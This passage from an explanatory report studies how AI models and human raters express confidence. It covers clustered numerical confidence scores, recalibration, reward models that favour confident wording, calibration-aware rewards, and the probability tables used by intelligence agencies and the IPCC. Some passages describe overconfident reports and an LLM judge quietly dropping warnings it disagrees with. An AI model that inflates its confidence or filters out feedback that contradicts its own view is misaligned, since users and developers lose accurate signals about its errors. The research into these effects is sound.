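The judge's opinion of the dose may still affect the score. Suppose it reads "possible" as 60% when it agrees with a warning and 10% when it doesn't, a gap about as large as the one Belem and colleagues found. If the developer counts anything above 50% as a warning, the judge will record only the warnings it agrees with. Developers pay for human feedback partly to find cases where models are wrong, and the judge would remove those cases. The labels would also exaggerate how often the judge and the raters agree.

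A developer can tell the judge to ignore what it knows. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) asks several models to score a sentence's confidence from its wording alone, and gives them examples of how people rated similar wording. Averaging their scores should cancel some of the models' individual biases, but not those they share. Telling a model to ignore information may not be enough either. When Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to ignore earlier judgments, the instruction helped with labels but not with numerical grades.

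Hiding the claim would be more reliable. The judge would see only "it's possible that X", so its beliefs about the claim could not affect the score. But this removes context that people use, such as how serious or common the harm is. To keep the context, a developer can put the same hedge in comments about true and false claims that raters would find equally serious, then compare the judge's scores. A large difference would show that the judge's own beliefs are affecting the scores.

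Comments with several hedges are also hard to turn into numbers. A rater might write, "I'm sure the dose is wrong, but it's unlikely to hurt anyone." Averaging the two expressions, as Duan and colleagues do for a model's answers, would give about 0.51, which describes neither the rater's confidence in the error nor the chance of harm. The judge needs to score each claim separately before the developer turns the comment into a label.

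## Are confidence reports in numbers more reliable than words?

A developer can ask the model for a percentage instead of having to interpret "very likely". Everyone reads 85% as the same number, so the developer doesn't need a table that converts words to numbers, whether it is based on how people read the words or, as with VOCAL, learned from the model's past answers. But a model can keep using the same few numbers, just as it does with words.

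### A scale of 101 values with three in regular use

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school math and common misconceptions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). Each model used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and its three most common numbers covered 78 to 92% of its answers.

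| Model | Commonest value | Share of answers with that value | Correct at that value | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 81% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 78% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 68% |

A number can look exact and still be as coarse as a word. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave two thirds of its answers a confidence score of 100, and 21% of those were wrong. The score worked like a stock phrase such as "I'm confident", because answers that received it were barely more likely to be right than the model's average answer.

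The models also rounded more than people do. Between 89 and 97% of their reports were multiples of 5, compared with 78 to 86% of the numbers people gave for probability words. Between 71 and 83% of reports were still multiples of 5 when the scale ran from 0 to 73. When it ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence, the reports bunched near 100 instead of spreading over the range. Dai and Wang suspect that the models tend to report numbers that were common in their training text.

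### What recalibration can and can't repair

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and reports 95% on most of them:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 68 | 85% | 10 points |
| 70% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 10 points |

The usual summary, expected calibration error, averages the gaps, weighting each by its number of answers. Here it is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10, or 10 points. A developer who knows this record can replace 95% with 85% and 70% with 60%, which reduces the calibration error on these questions to zero.

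Of the model's 20 wrong answers, 12 are among the 80 it marked 95%. Adjusting the reported numbers can't separate these 12 from the 68 correct answers, because it changes all 80 reports in the same way. The words "very likely" and "likely" would have sorted the answers equally well. A model that reported 80% every time would also be perfectly calibrated on these questions, but its reports wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

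Clustering also makes calibration error harder to measure. Researchers usually sort confidence values into ranges before comparing them with accuracy, and when most values are 90, 95 or 100, the result depends on where the ranges begin and end. Dai and Wang calculated GPT-5.2's calibration error on the knowledge questions twice, using the same answers and confidence reports. The error was 8.2 points with ten equally wide ranges and 5.1 points with ten ranges that held equal numbers of answers.

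### Does a 0 to 20 scale help?

To compare scales, Dai and Wang measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They set a cutoff, such as 90%, and found the share of right answers above it (H) and the share of wrong answers above it (F). They then converted each share to a position on a bell curve, written z, and subtracted:

meta-d′ = z(H) − z(F)

If confidence is above the cutoff for 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong answers, meta-d′ is 1, because 84% corresponds to one standard deviation above the middle of the normal curve and 50% corresponds to the middle. If the two percentages are equal, meta-d′ is 0, and the confidence reports carry no information about correctness. Dividing meta-d′ by d′, a similar measure for the task itself, gives a ratio that adjusts for question difficulty. A ratio of 1 is supposed to mean that the reports capture all the information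 available in the task.

All six models and a seventh added for this test had their highest ratio on a scale from 0 to 20. Switching from a 0 to 100 scale to a 0 to 20 scale raised GPT-5.2's ratio from 0.92 to 0.95, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.74 to 0.79, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. Scales of 0 to 10 and 0 to 50 did about as well as 0 to 100 on average, and every model had its lowest ratio on the 0 to 5 scale.

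The gain for GPT-5.2 is small. Its meta-d′ rose from 1.84 to 1.92. If the confidence cutoff were set so that half of its wrong answers were above it, the share of right answers above it would rise from 96.7% to 97.3%. Calibration error on the knowledge questions seemed to fall more, from 8.2 to 5.4 points, but with equal numbers of answers in each confidence range it fell only from 5.1 to 4.8.

A model that rounds its confidence to multiples of 5 loses no precision when the scale changes from 0–100 to 0–20, because both give it 21 possible answers. The shorter scale's gain might come from removing familiar answers such as 95, since people rarely describe their confidence as 19 out of 20.

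However, some of the published figures are inconsistent. If Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it marked 100 and on 78% overall, then it marked 69% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones 100. Even if its other reports separated right from wrong perfectly, the chance that a right answer had a higher value than a wrong one, counting ties as half, would be only about 0.6. Dai and Wang report 0.79. Either at least one of these figures is wrong or they come from different sets of answers. The clustering is so pronounced that this discrepancy hardly affects that finding, but the gains from the 0 to 20 scale need an independent test.

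A shorter scale can also make estimates less accurate. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models problems with a known correct probability, and shorter scales increased their errors. Rounding may be part of the reason. On a scale from 0 to 20, the closest whole number to a probability of 8.3% is 2, which means 10%. Such a scale may suit a model's confidence in its own answers but still be too coarse for estimating small risks.

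### Five estimates instead of one

People can sometimes improve an estimate by making a second one and averaging the two. Jhang's main experiments, published in November 2026, tested whether something similar works for models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Depending on the format, the model gave either a single probability or five, with a weight on each of the five for how likely it was to be right.

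One question described a keen hiker and birdwatcher and asked how likely he was to be a long-haul truck driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when it gave a single number. When it gave five estimates, they were 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Their weighted average was 1.925%, almost the same as the single answer.

The longer format brought no general improvement across the tasks. Of 45 tests Jhang planned in advance, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction, and only one of those effects, an increase in error, was larger than the minimum he had set for a meaningful effect.

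A later experiment tested the effects of asking for weights and of using them separately. Asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points, compared with asking for several estimates without weights. Once a model had produced weights, the errors changed by less than 0.1 points when Jhang used them instead of a plain average. So the request for weights seems to have changed the estimates themselves. The five numbers also come from a single response, in which each can influence the next, so their errors don't cancel as those of five separate judges might.

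### Confidence or commitment?

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer at least as much as the answer's correctness. Researchers usually treat stated confidence as an estimate of correctness. In the study, each of eight model configurations answered a question and then rated its confidence. Later it saw the question and its answer again and chose either to give that answer to a user or to reply "I don't know". The request for confidence didn't mention this later choice.

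Kumaran scored how well confidence predicted the later choice and how well it predicted correctness, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and format, the score for the later choice was higher by 0.16 on average.

He also compared words with numbers in four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning. The models reported their confidence either by picking one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or by giving an integer from 0 to 100. Both formats predicted correctness weakly, with labels scoring between 0.53 and 0.65 and numbers between 0.51 and 0.68. The format had no significant effect on the gap between commitment and correctness. The models' internal probabilities for the answer options predicted correctness better, scoring between 0.62 and 0.80.

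The prompt printed a range beside each label, such as 0.8 to 0.9 for "Highly likely", so this isn't a test of words by themselves. It does show that a bare number has no clear advantage over a label with a defined range. In one case the number was much worse. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, more than 98% of Gemma 4 31B's confidence reports were 100, which left almost no variation to analyze.

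Confidence could predict a model's choices better than it predicts correctness even if it is the model's best estimate of being right. For example, if a model withholds every answer it rates below 60%, its confidence will predict its choices perfectly but correctness only imperfectly. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of the confidence labels that the internal probabilities could account for. What remained still predicted the later choice (a median of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

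The test assumes that the internal probabilities capture most of the evidence about correctness, which is reasonable for those four models. The internal probabilities are a poorer guide for reasoning models, where stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of seven comparisons. The reasoning models also showed the gap between commitment and correctness, but its cause is less certain there.

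A developer can learn a lot about which answers a model will stick to from its stated confidence. But before using these reports to decide which answers a person should check, the developer needs to compare them with known correct answers.

### Does human feedback reward confident wording?

If raters prefer answers that sound sure, a reward model will learn this preference and training will pass it on to the language model. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for this preference in several public datasets of human preferences. Hedges such as "I think" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters seemed to dislike hedging rather than like certainty.

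This doesn't show that the hedge caused the rejection, because hedged answers may be worse. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to express their certainty, 32% of the hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of the confident ones. A rater who knew the subject could therefore reject hedged answers more often than confident ones without caring about the wording.

The reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger preference. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities followed by only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 2.68 between confident and hedged openings means odds of about 15 to 1 in favor of the confident ones. These openings contained no answer, so the gap may differ for complete replies.

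Later that year, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They attached a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of a response and a score of 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether the response was good or bad. The copies were otherwise identical, so the stated confidence must have caused the difference in ratings.

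The effect on the finished language model is less clear. Leng and colleagues found that models reported high confidence more often after RLHF, and write that standard training made calibration worse. But for Llama 3 8B, calibration error fell in nine of their 12 comparisons, mainly because the model became more accurate. On math problems with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and calibration error fell from 44 to 26 points. If overconfidence accounts for the whole error, the model's average confidence was about 98.5% before RLHF and rose to 99.6%.

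One of their remedies changes the reward during training. If r is the reward for the answer without its confidence statement, r̄ is the running average reward, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, then

new reward = r + 2 × (r − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

If the model states 90% confidence, an answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8, and one that scores 1 point below average loses 0.8. Stating 10% on the poor answer would have gained 0.8. On common-sense questions that Llama 3 8B answered directly, training with this rule cut calibration error to 4.6 points, from 17.3 with standard training. But the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one hardly changed, from 0.582 to 0.584. As in the example with 95% and 85%, the stated confidence became more realistic on average but no more useful for identifying wrong answers.

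### Rewards that depend on the truth

For questions with a checkable answer, developers can replace the reward model with a test of correctness. Raters' dislike of hedging then no longer affects the reward, but this change doesn't by itself produce good confidence reports. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a reward based only on correctness does nothing to discourage confident errors.

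Several recent methods therefore add a penalty for misplaced confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the version by Damani and colleagues, where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
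|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence, c, equals the true chance of being right. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses an algebraically equivalent reward, 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. Before training, most of the model's errors came with high confidence. Afterward, it reported much lower confidence on the answers it got wrong. The adjusted reward in the 2024 experiment did not improve how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones on common-sense questions.

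Clustering can hinder this training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* explains that the algorithm learns only from reports the model produces. If every sampled answer to a question comes with a reported confidence of 95%, the rewards differ only by whether the answer was right, and the algorithm has no direct evidence that reporting 60% would have received a higher reward.

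Another approach is to train models to choose hedges that match their confidence. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema and colleagues have a model answer each training question ten times. They measure its confidence in an answer by how rarely its other answers contradict it, then add a matching hedge, such as "very likely" for 80 to 90%, and train the model on the rewritten answers. On a scale where 0.5 means that the hedges are unrelated to this confidence and 1 means that they match it perfectly, three small models rose from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79. Asking the untrained models to express uncertainty reached only 0.55 to 0.59. For the largest of the three models, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points after training.

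The method needs no raters, so their dislike of hedging can't affect it. But it matches the model's confidence words to how consistently it gives the same answer, not to whether the answer is correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times will learn to describe that answer as certain.

### How people read a model's confidence

Readers tend to trust a plain statement about as much as one that claims certainty. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of replies to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on replies that began with something like "I'm certain". When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A model that never hedges therefore sounds sure of everything, even if training never rewarded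 it for claiming certainty.

In further tests, participants saw complete answers and learned after each one whether relying on it had been right. When five early answers were wrong but confidently worded, participants made the right decision 76% of the time in that phase and 86% later, after the wording had become reliable. When five early answers were correct but hedged, the figures were 66% and 98%. Each group had only 25 people, but the contrast suggests that users recover more fully from a model's excessive caution than from its overconfidence. Developers could account for this in training, since *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes reward schemes designed to favor either excessive caution or overconfidence.

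The length of a model's explanation also affects how much people trust its answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated accuracy. Longer explanations raised their estimates further, even when the extra text didn't make the answers more accurate.

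Steyvers and colleagues then prompted the models to write explanations with low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the probability the model assigned internally to its answer, people's estimates of whether the answer was correct were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, and the models got between 37% and 50% of them wrong. People may overestimate accuracy less in everyday use, where questions are easier.

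More detailed displays don't necessarily help. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that showing uncertainty for individual pieces of text made people agree with the model more often, without making them better at finding its errors. Showing uncertainty for the whole answer made people less sure of their own final answers.

### A word and a number together

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compares these formats and notes that percentages are precise but can be hard to interpret and act on, while words are easier to understand but mean different things to different readers. Giving both, as in "very likely (about 85%)", would reduce both problems. The number stops one reader from taking "very likely" as 75% and another as 95%, and the word helps a reader who is unsure what to do with 85% see that the answer is probably safe to use for an ordinary purpose.

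Adding a number would not remove a phrase's slant, so "possible (about 40%)" would still sound more encouraging than "not certain (about 40%)". Pairing a phrase with a number also makes the report easier to read but not more accurate, since Kumaran's labels with printed ranges predicted correctness no better than bare numbers.

As with words alone, the number should come from the model's record on similar questions. In the example with 100 answers, the 80 that the model marked 95% would be labeled "very likely (about 85%)". The label includes "about" because 80 answers are too few to distinguish a true rate of 85% from one of 80% or 90%.

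## Does giving words fixed numerical meanings work?

Writers can define a phrase every time they use it, as in "very likely (about 85%)". Organizations more often define each phrase once, in a table that writers and readers share. Kent wanted such a table in 1964. American and British intelligence agencies, NATO, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, now each have one.

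### Four tables, four meanings

The American table is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Analysts must choose from seven terms, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5%) to "almost certain" (95 to 99%). Each term has a synonym, such as "probable" for "likely", and analysts who mix the two sets must add a note that the two sets express the same probabilities.

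The British table, in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), also has seven steps but leaves gaps between them. "Highly unlikely" ends at about 20% and "unlikely" starts at about 25%, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 22% has to round. The table has no term for an even chance.

The IPCC's ranges overlap instead. "Likely" means 66 to 100% and "very likely" means 90 to 100%, so a 95% chance is both. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out this scale, and the *Summary for Policymakers* for the IPCC's sixth report keeps it. The NATO table below comes from Mandel and Irwin (2021), who tested it on readers in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*.

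| | United States | Britain | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very or highly likely | 80–95% | 80–90% | over 90% | 90–100% |
| likely | 55–80% | 55–75% | 60–90% | 66–100% |
| middle term | roughly even chance, 45–55% | realistic possibility, 40 to under 50% | even chance, 40–60% | about as likely as not, 33–66% |
| unlikely | 20–45% | 25–35% | 10–40% | 0–33% |
| very or highly unlikely | 5–20% | 10–20% | under 10% | 0–10% |

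A 42% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one, an "even chance" at NATO, and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist.

The tables also change over time. An older one from Britain's Defence Intelligence, which Ho and colleagues reproduce, put "realistic possibility" at 25 to 50%, so it included a 30% chance, which is now "unlikely". Kucharski's quiz participants also disagreed most about "realistic possibility", although the UK government writes that its terms match the average reader's understanding as closely as possible.

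### Do readers use the table?

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) had 223 people at the University of Illinois read 13 sentences from an IPCC report. For each sentence, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought its authors had in mind. One group had no table, a second could open the IPCC's table at any time, and two more saw a numerical range next to the probability word.

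Only 6% of readers' ranges for the four main words lay entirely within the official ranges when readers had no table, compared with 13.5% when the table was a click away. Among readers who saw no numbers in the text, the median best estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Numbers in the text lowered the medians to 24% for "unlikely" and 17% for "very unlikely", and reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

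Two in five estimates were still wrong when the answer was in the sentence, perhaps partly because some of the sentences were hard to follow. To get enough examples of "unlikely" and "very unlikely", the researchers had reworded four sentences, and three ended up with double negatives. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would not become more frequent. A reader who missed the "not" would probably have given a high number.

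*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, a later study by Budescu, Por and colleagues, repeated the comparison with 25 samples of people in 24 countries. According to Fordham University, most participants put "very likely" at around 70%, although the official range starts at 90%. Adding numbers to the text doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme words.

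Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers*, also tested a pop-up that showed the range when readers moved the mouse over the word. They showed 924 people, about half of them Australian, eight sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what probability the authors meant. Everyone read the same sentences, but in one of four formats:

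| Where the official range was | Overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside it |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| in a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| in a pop-up over the word | 40% | 65% |
| in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

The overlap is the number of percentage points that the reader's range and the official range share, divided by the number they cover together. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15% and the official range is 5 to 20%, the two ranges share 10 points out of 19, or 53%.

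This measure penalizes readers whose ranges are narrower than the official one. Someone who takes "even chance" to mean 45 to 55% scores 50% against an official range of 40 to 60%, despite being entirely inside it. Mandel and Irwin (2021) therefore reanalyzed the data in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, counting how much of each reader's own range lay inside the official one. The scores rose, but the comparison between formats gave much the same result.

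### Why definitions don't stick

The simplest reason is that people often don't look at the definitions. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, 47% of the people given a link to the table ever opened it, and they did so for an average of two sentences out of eight. The table was open for only about one answer in eight overall. The pop-up was open for about one in four, but only after the researchers had added instructions pointing it out. In a pilot, 4 of 12 people had noticed it.

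Among people who used the table at least once, the overlap rose to 44% with the link and 49% with the pop-up, still well below the 66% with brackets. But even these people answered many questions without looking at the table, so the figures don't show how well it works for someone who checks it every time.

Readers' habitual understanding of the words is a second obstacle. Mandel and Irwin showed participants NATO's table just before the question and let them look at it again before answering. Among those whose forecast used only the word "likely" or "unlikely", 40% gave a best estimate inside NATO's range for that word. Looking at the table again helped these readers, but they still did worse than participants whose forecast included a number.

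Writers also have trouble keeping to official terms and meanings. Dhami (2018) found that intelligence analysts use a wide variety of phrases to express uncertainty, but not all of the official ones, and that they may use some official phrases in unofficial ways. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* tells analysts to use the official terms and to explain any other probability wording. Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both* that climate scientists have also faced criticism for applying the IPCC's framework inconsistently.

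Context is the hardest problem, because a table gives a word the same range in every context. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters, who learn to connect particular phrases with particular numbers. When the context changed, the forecasters' numbers varied as much as other people's. In the Illinois experiment, people gave "likely" a higher number in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about sea level rising by a stated number of meters. Budescu and colleagues suggest that the vagueness of the first event affected how people read the word, though the two events differ in other ways too. If they are right, defining "likely" in the phrase "likely to cause serious harm" will only partly work until someone also defines "serious harm".

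### Building the table from usage

Readers who never look at a table of definitions can still interpret the words as it defines them, if the table matches what they already think the words mean. Wintle's readers put 59% of their best estimates inside the American ranges without seeing them. In a 2012 IPCC experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, readers without a table put only 21% inside the IPCC's ranges. One difference is that the IPCC's "very likely" starts at 90%, far above where most people put it, though the sentences and readers also differed.

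Ho and colleagues therefore took the ranges from people's own answers instead. Their preferred method uses the membership functions described earlier, which peak at a word's best value and fall to 0 at its lowest and highest values. It sets the boundary between two neighboring words at the probability where their average curves cross.

Suppose two readers give these values:

| | "Very unlikely" (lowest, best, highest) | "Unlikely" (lowest, best, highest) |
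|---|---|---|
| First reader | 0, 5, 20 | 10, 25, 45 |
| Second reader | 0, 10, 30 | 15, 30, 45 |

For the first reader, "very unlikely" fits a probability p between 5% and 20% to the degree (20 − p)/15, and "unlikely" fits a probability between 10% and 25% to the degree (p − 10)/15. The two are equal at 15%, where each word fits to a degree of 0.33. The second reader's curves cross at about 21%. To find the group's boundary, we average the curves for each word:

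| Probability | "Very unlikely": first, second, average | "Unlikely": first, second, average |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.33, 0.75, 0.54 | 0.33, 0, 0.17 |
| 18% | 0.13, 0.60, 0.37 | 0.53, 0.20, 0.37 |
| 21% | 0, 0.45, 0.23 | 0.73, 0.40, 0.57 |

The averages meet at 18%, so the table would define "very unlikely" as 0 to 18% and start "unlikely" there. The second reader would still call a 20% chance "very unlikely". The table fits the group better than either reader's own boundary would, but it can't fit both readers exactly.

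With answers from more than 300 Americans, Ho and colleagues got these ranges:

| Word | IPCC | From usage |
|---|---|---|
| very likely | over 90% | 75–100% |
| likely | over 66% | 40–75% |
| unlikely | under 33% | 15–40% |
| very unlikely | under 10% | 0–15% |

The next test was how often other people's best estimates for the IPCC sentences fell inside each set of ranges. The new ranges contained 50% of British readers' estimates and the IPCC's contained 27%. For Australians, it was 45% and 25%. In a second study, ranges built from the answers of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts contained 79% of the answers of a group of British analysts, compared with 53% for the official American table and 56% for the official British table of the time.

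The new ranges in the climate study are 25 points wide on average and the IPCC's are about 22, so the new ones would contain more answers by chance. That difference is too small to explain all of the gain. More importantly, none of these readers saw the new tables, so the test shows that the new ranges describe what people already mean, but it doesn't show whether publishing them would change how anyone reads a report.

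Defining words by how people commonly use them also makes it hard to distinguish probabilities at the ends of the scale. If "very unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 15%, a one in ten chance of harm and a one in a thousand chance get the same word. A developer who cares about rare but serious harms would need extra options for small probabilities, with the numbers written out.

### Should the words go altogether?

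Mandel and Irwin think organizations should stop trying to improve their tables that assign numerical ranges to words. Their 1,202 participants, from Canada and the United States, read a forecast that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive, or that half would die. The forecast gave the chance as a word, a word with a numerical range, or a range alone.

| Format | Best estimates inside the official range | Answers between 49 and 51% |
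|---|---|---|
| "likely" | 40% | 37% |
| "likely", with "60% - 90%" after it | 69% | 9% |
| "60% - 90%" | 69% | 6% |

With words alone, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. Adding the word to the number didn't improve agreement. People's best estimates also didn't differ significantly depending on whether the table they had seen beforehand contained numbers or only listed the terms in order.

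The experiment probably makes words look worse than they are. The forecast was about "half" of the civilians, and people who saw no other number in the sentence may have taken their 50% from there. Careless answers also limit how well any format can score. When the sentence gave only the range, 31% of people still gave a best estimate outside it, and about a fifth of all participants gave one outside their own lowest and highest values. The highest score this test could produce may be around 70%, which would put the words' 40% closer to the maximum than it appears.

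Mandel and Irwin raise another objection to putting ranges beside words. The "60% - 90%" after "likely" defines the word, but a reader could take it as the analyst's own margin of error. Without the word, an analyst who believes the chance is between 75% and 80% can give that range.

Ho and colleagues reply, in effect, that writers can keep the word and still narrow the range, for example by writing "very likely" with "between 90% and 95%" when they are sure enough. They prefer the combination because some people want words and others want numbers. In the Illinois experiment, a group shown narrower ranges than the official ones also gave narrower ranges themselves, so readers notice such differences.

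Both sides agree that the sentence should include the number. Whether it should also keep the word probably depends on how well the two match. Mandel and Irwin cite a 2016 study in which people overestimated the risks of a cancer treatment far more when the text called a side effect "common" and added "up to 1 in 10" than when it gave only the number. Laypeople usually take "common" to mean well over 10%, so adding the word raised their estimates. "Likely (55–80%)" should mislead readers less, because most people would have guessed a number in that range anyway.

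### Definitions in rater instructions

None of these experiments had people judge AI outputs, and most tested how readers interpret words. A rater instead has to choose a word for an impression. The closest evidence comes from a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts put numbers such as "1/10" beside their probability words between 2004 and 2011. Wintle and colleagues report that the analysts resisted at first but got used to the numbers, and that the practice drew more attention to their probability judgments. The account comes from the person who ran the trial, which had no comparison group.

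Still, the reasons tables fail should apply to raters as well. A guideline document on a separate page is like a table behind a link. If raters opened it for one judgment in eight, they would make the other seven from memory and habit. Putting the definition next to each answer option takes up only screen space. Instead of "potentially harmful", the options could read "fewer than 5 in 100 users would come to harm", "5 to 50 in 100" and "more than 50 in 100". The choice of ranges may influence raters, as other numbers on a scale do, so a developer should test more than one set.

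Defining the words also gives the developer better codes for them. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes how the British government uses its intelligence terms to score the likelihood of attacks from 1 to 5, much as developers turn raters' words into whole numbers. But coding the seven American terms from 1 to 7 makes "very likely" (6) three times as probable as "very unlikely" (2). Using the middle of each official range, 87.5% and 12.5%, makes it seven times as probable. These midpoints are better codes only if raters have used the definitions.

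Intensity words such as "very bad" are harder to define than probability words because they have no unit comparable to a percentage. Writing "very bad (1 out of 5)" doesn't help, because the 1 is also undefined. A developer can instead describe faults that a rater can find in the answer. For questions about medicines, "very bad" could become "recommends more than the maximum dose on the label", and "bad" could become "recommends a safe dose but doesn't say how often to take it". Raters who disagree can then check the answer against the medicine's label.

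Such descriptions also have drawbacks. An answer that invents a medical study fits neither option, so raters need a way to report faults that the developer didn't foresee. They also need to know the maximum dose or have time to look it up. The developer, rather than the raters, decides which fault is worse. That may be right for drug doses, but on questions where raters' values differ, a strict definition can produce agreement by preventing some raters from applying their own judgment.

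More detail doesn't always make language models' judgments steadier. Their scores still shifted with the scale when Jo and colleagues gave them a detailed rubric. A developer could test whether detail helps human raters by randomly assigning them to instructions with no definitions, definitions on a separate page, or definitions beside each option. All three groups would judge answers with known faults, and the developer would count how many labels match the definitions. With about 90 raters per group, each judging one answer, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the last two groups as large as the one Wintle and colleagues found between definitions behind a link and definitions in brackets (64% and 82%). The answers should include some faults that the definitions don't mention, to show whether raters who follow a list stop noticing other faults.

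## Which ways of asking raters reduce the distortion?

Even with good definitions, raters have to fit their impressions to someone else's words. A developer can instead ask questions that rely less on such words, or have everyone rate the same examples to learn how each person uses the words.

### Choosing between two responses

Raters who only have to pick the better of two responses don't need to agree on what "good" means. Their choices can also show differences that grades miss. In the HelpSteer2 data, Wang and colleagues found that raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness grades.

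Chance could account for much of this consistency. The raters had no option for a tie, and only the three closest of up to five answers counted. Suppose two responses are equally good and each rater picks one at random as "slightly better". Three raters will all agree 25% of the time, and at least three of four will agree 62.5% of the time. With five raters, at least three will always agree, so the procedure will always record a preference. A better test would give the pairs with equal grades to new raters and count how often they chose the same response as the first group.

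The same procedure inflates the agreement between raters. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement on the direction and strength of preferences rose from 0.489 in the raw answers to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues removed outlying answers and widely disputed pairs. Removing disagreement raises agreement whether or not the remaining labels are more accurate.

Paired choices can also depend on the order of the responses. Raters preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later response may have made a stronger impression, or that better models wrote Response 2 more often. Randomizing the order keeps any order effect from favoring one model, but it doesn't make individual choices stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters repeated only 68% of their choices three days later.

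A plain choice between two responses also doesn't show whether either is good. If both recommend a dangerous dose, one still wins unless raters can reject both. Nor does a plain choice show how strongly the rater prefers the winner, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* gives the example of an AI system choosing between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Knowing how people rank the three outcomes isn't enough to decide between the actions. If people only slightly prefer the good result to the mediocre one, the system should probably choose the safe action, but if they strongly prefer it, the risk might be worth taking.

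### Picking the best and the worst

In best-worst scaling, a rater sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. If A is the best and D the worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. Two choices therefore settle five of the six possible comparisons, leaving only B against C. Each item appears in several sets with different companions, and its score is

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

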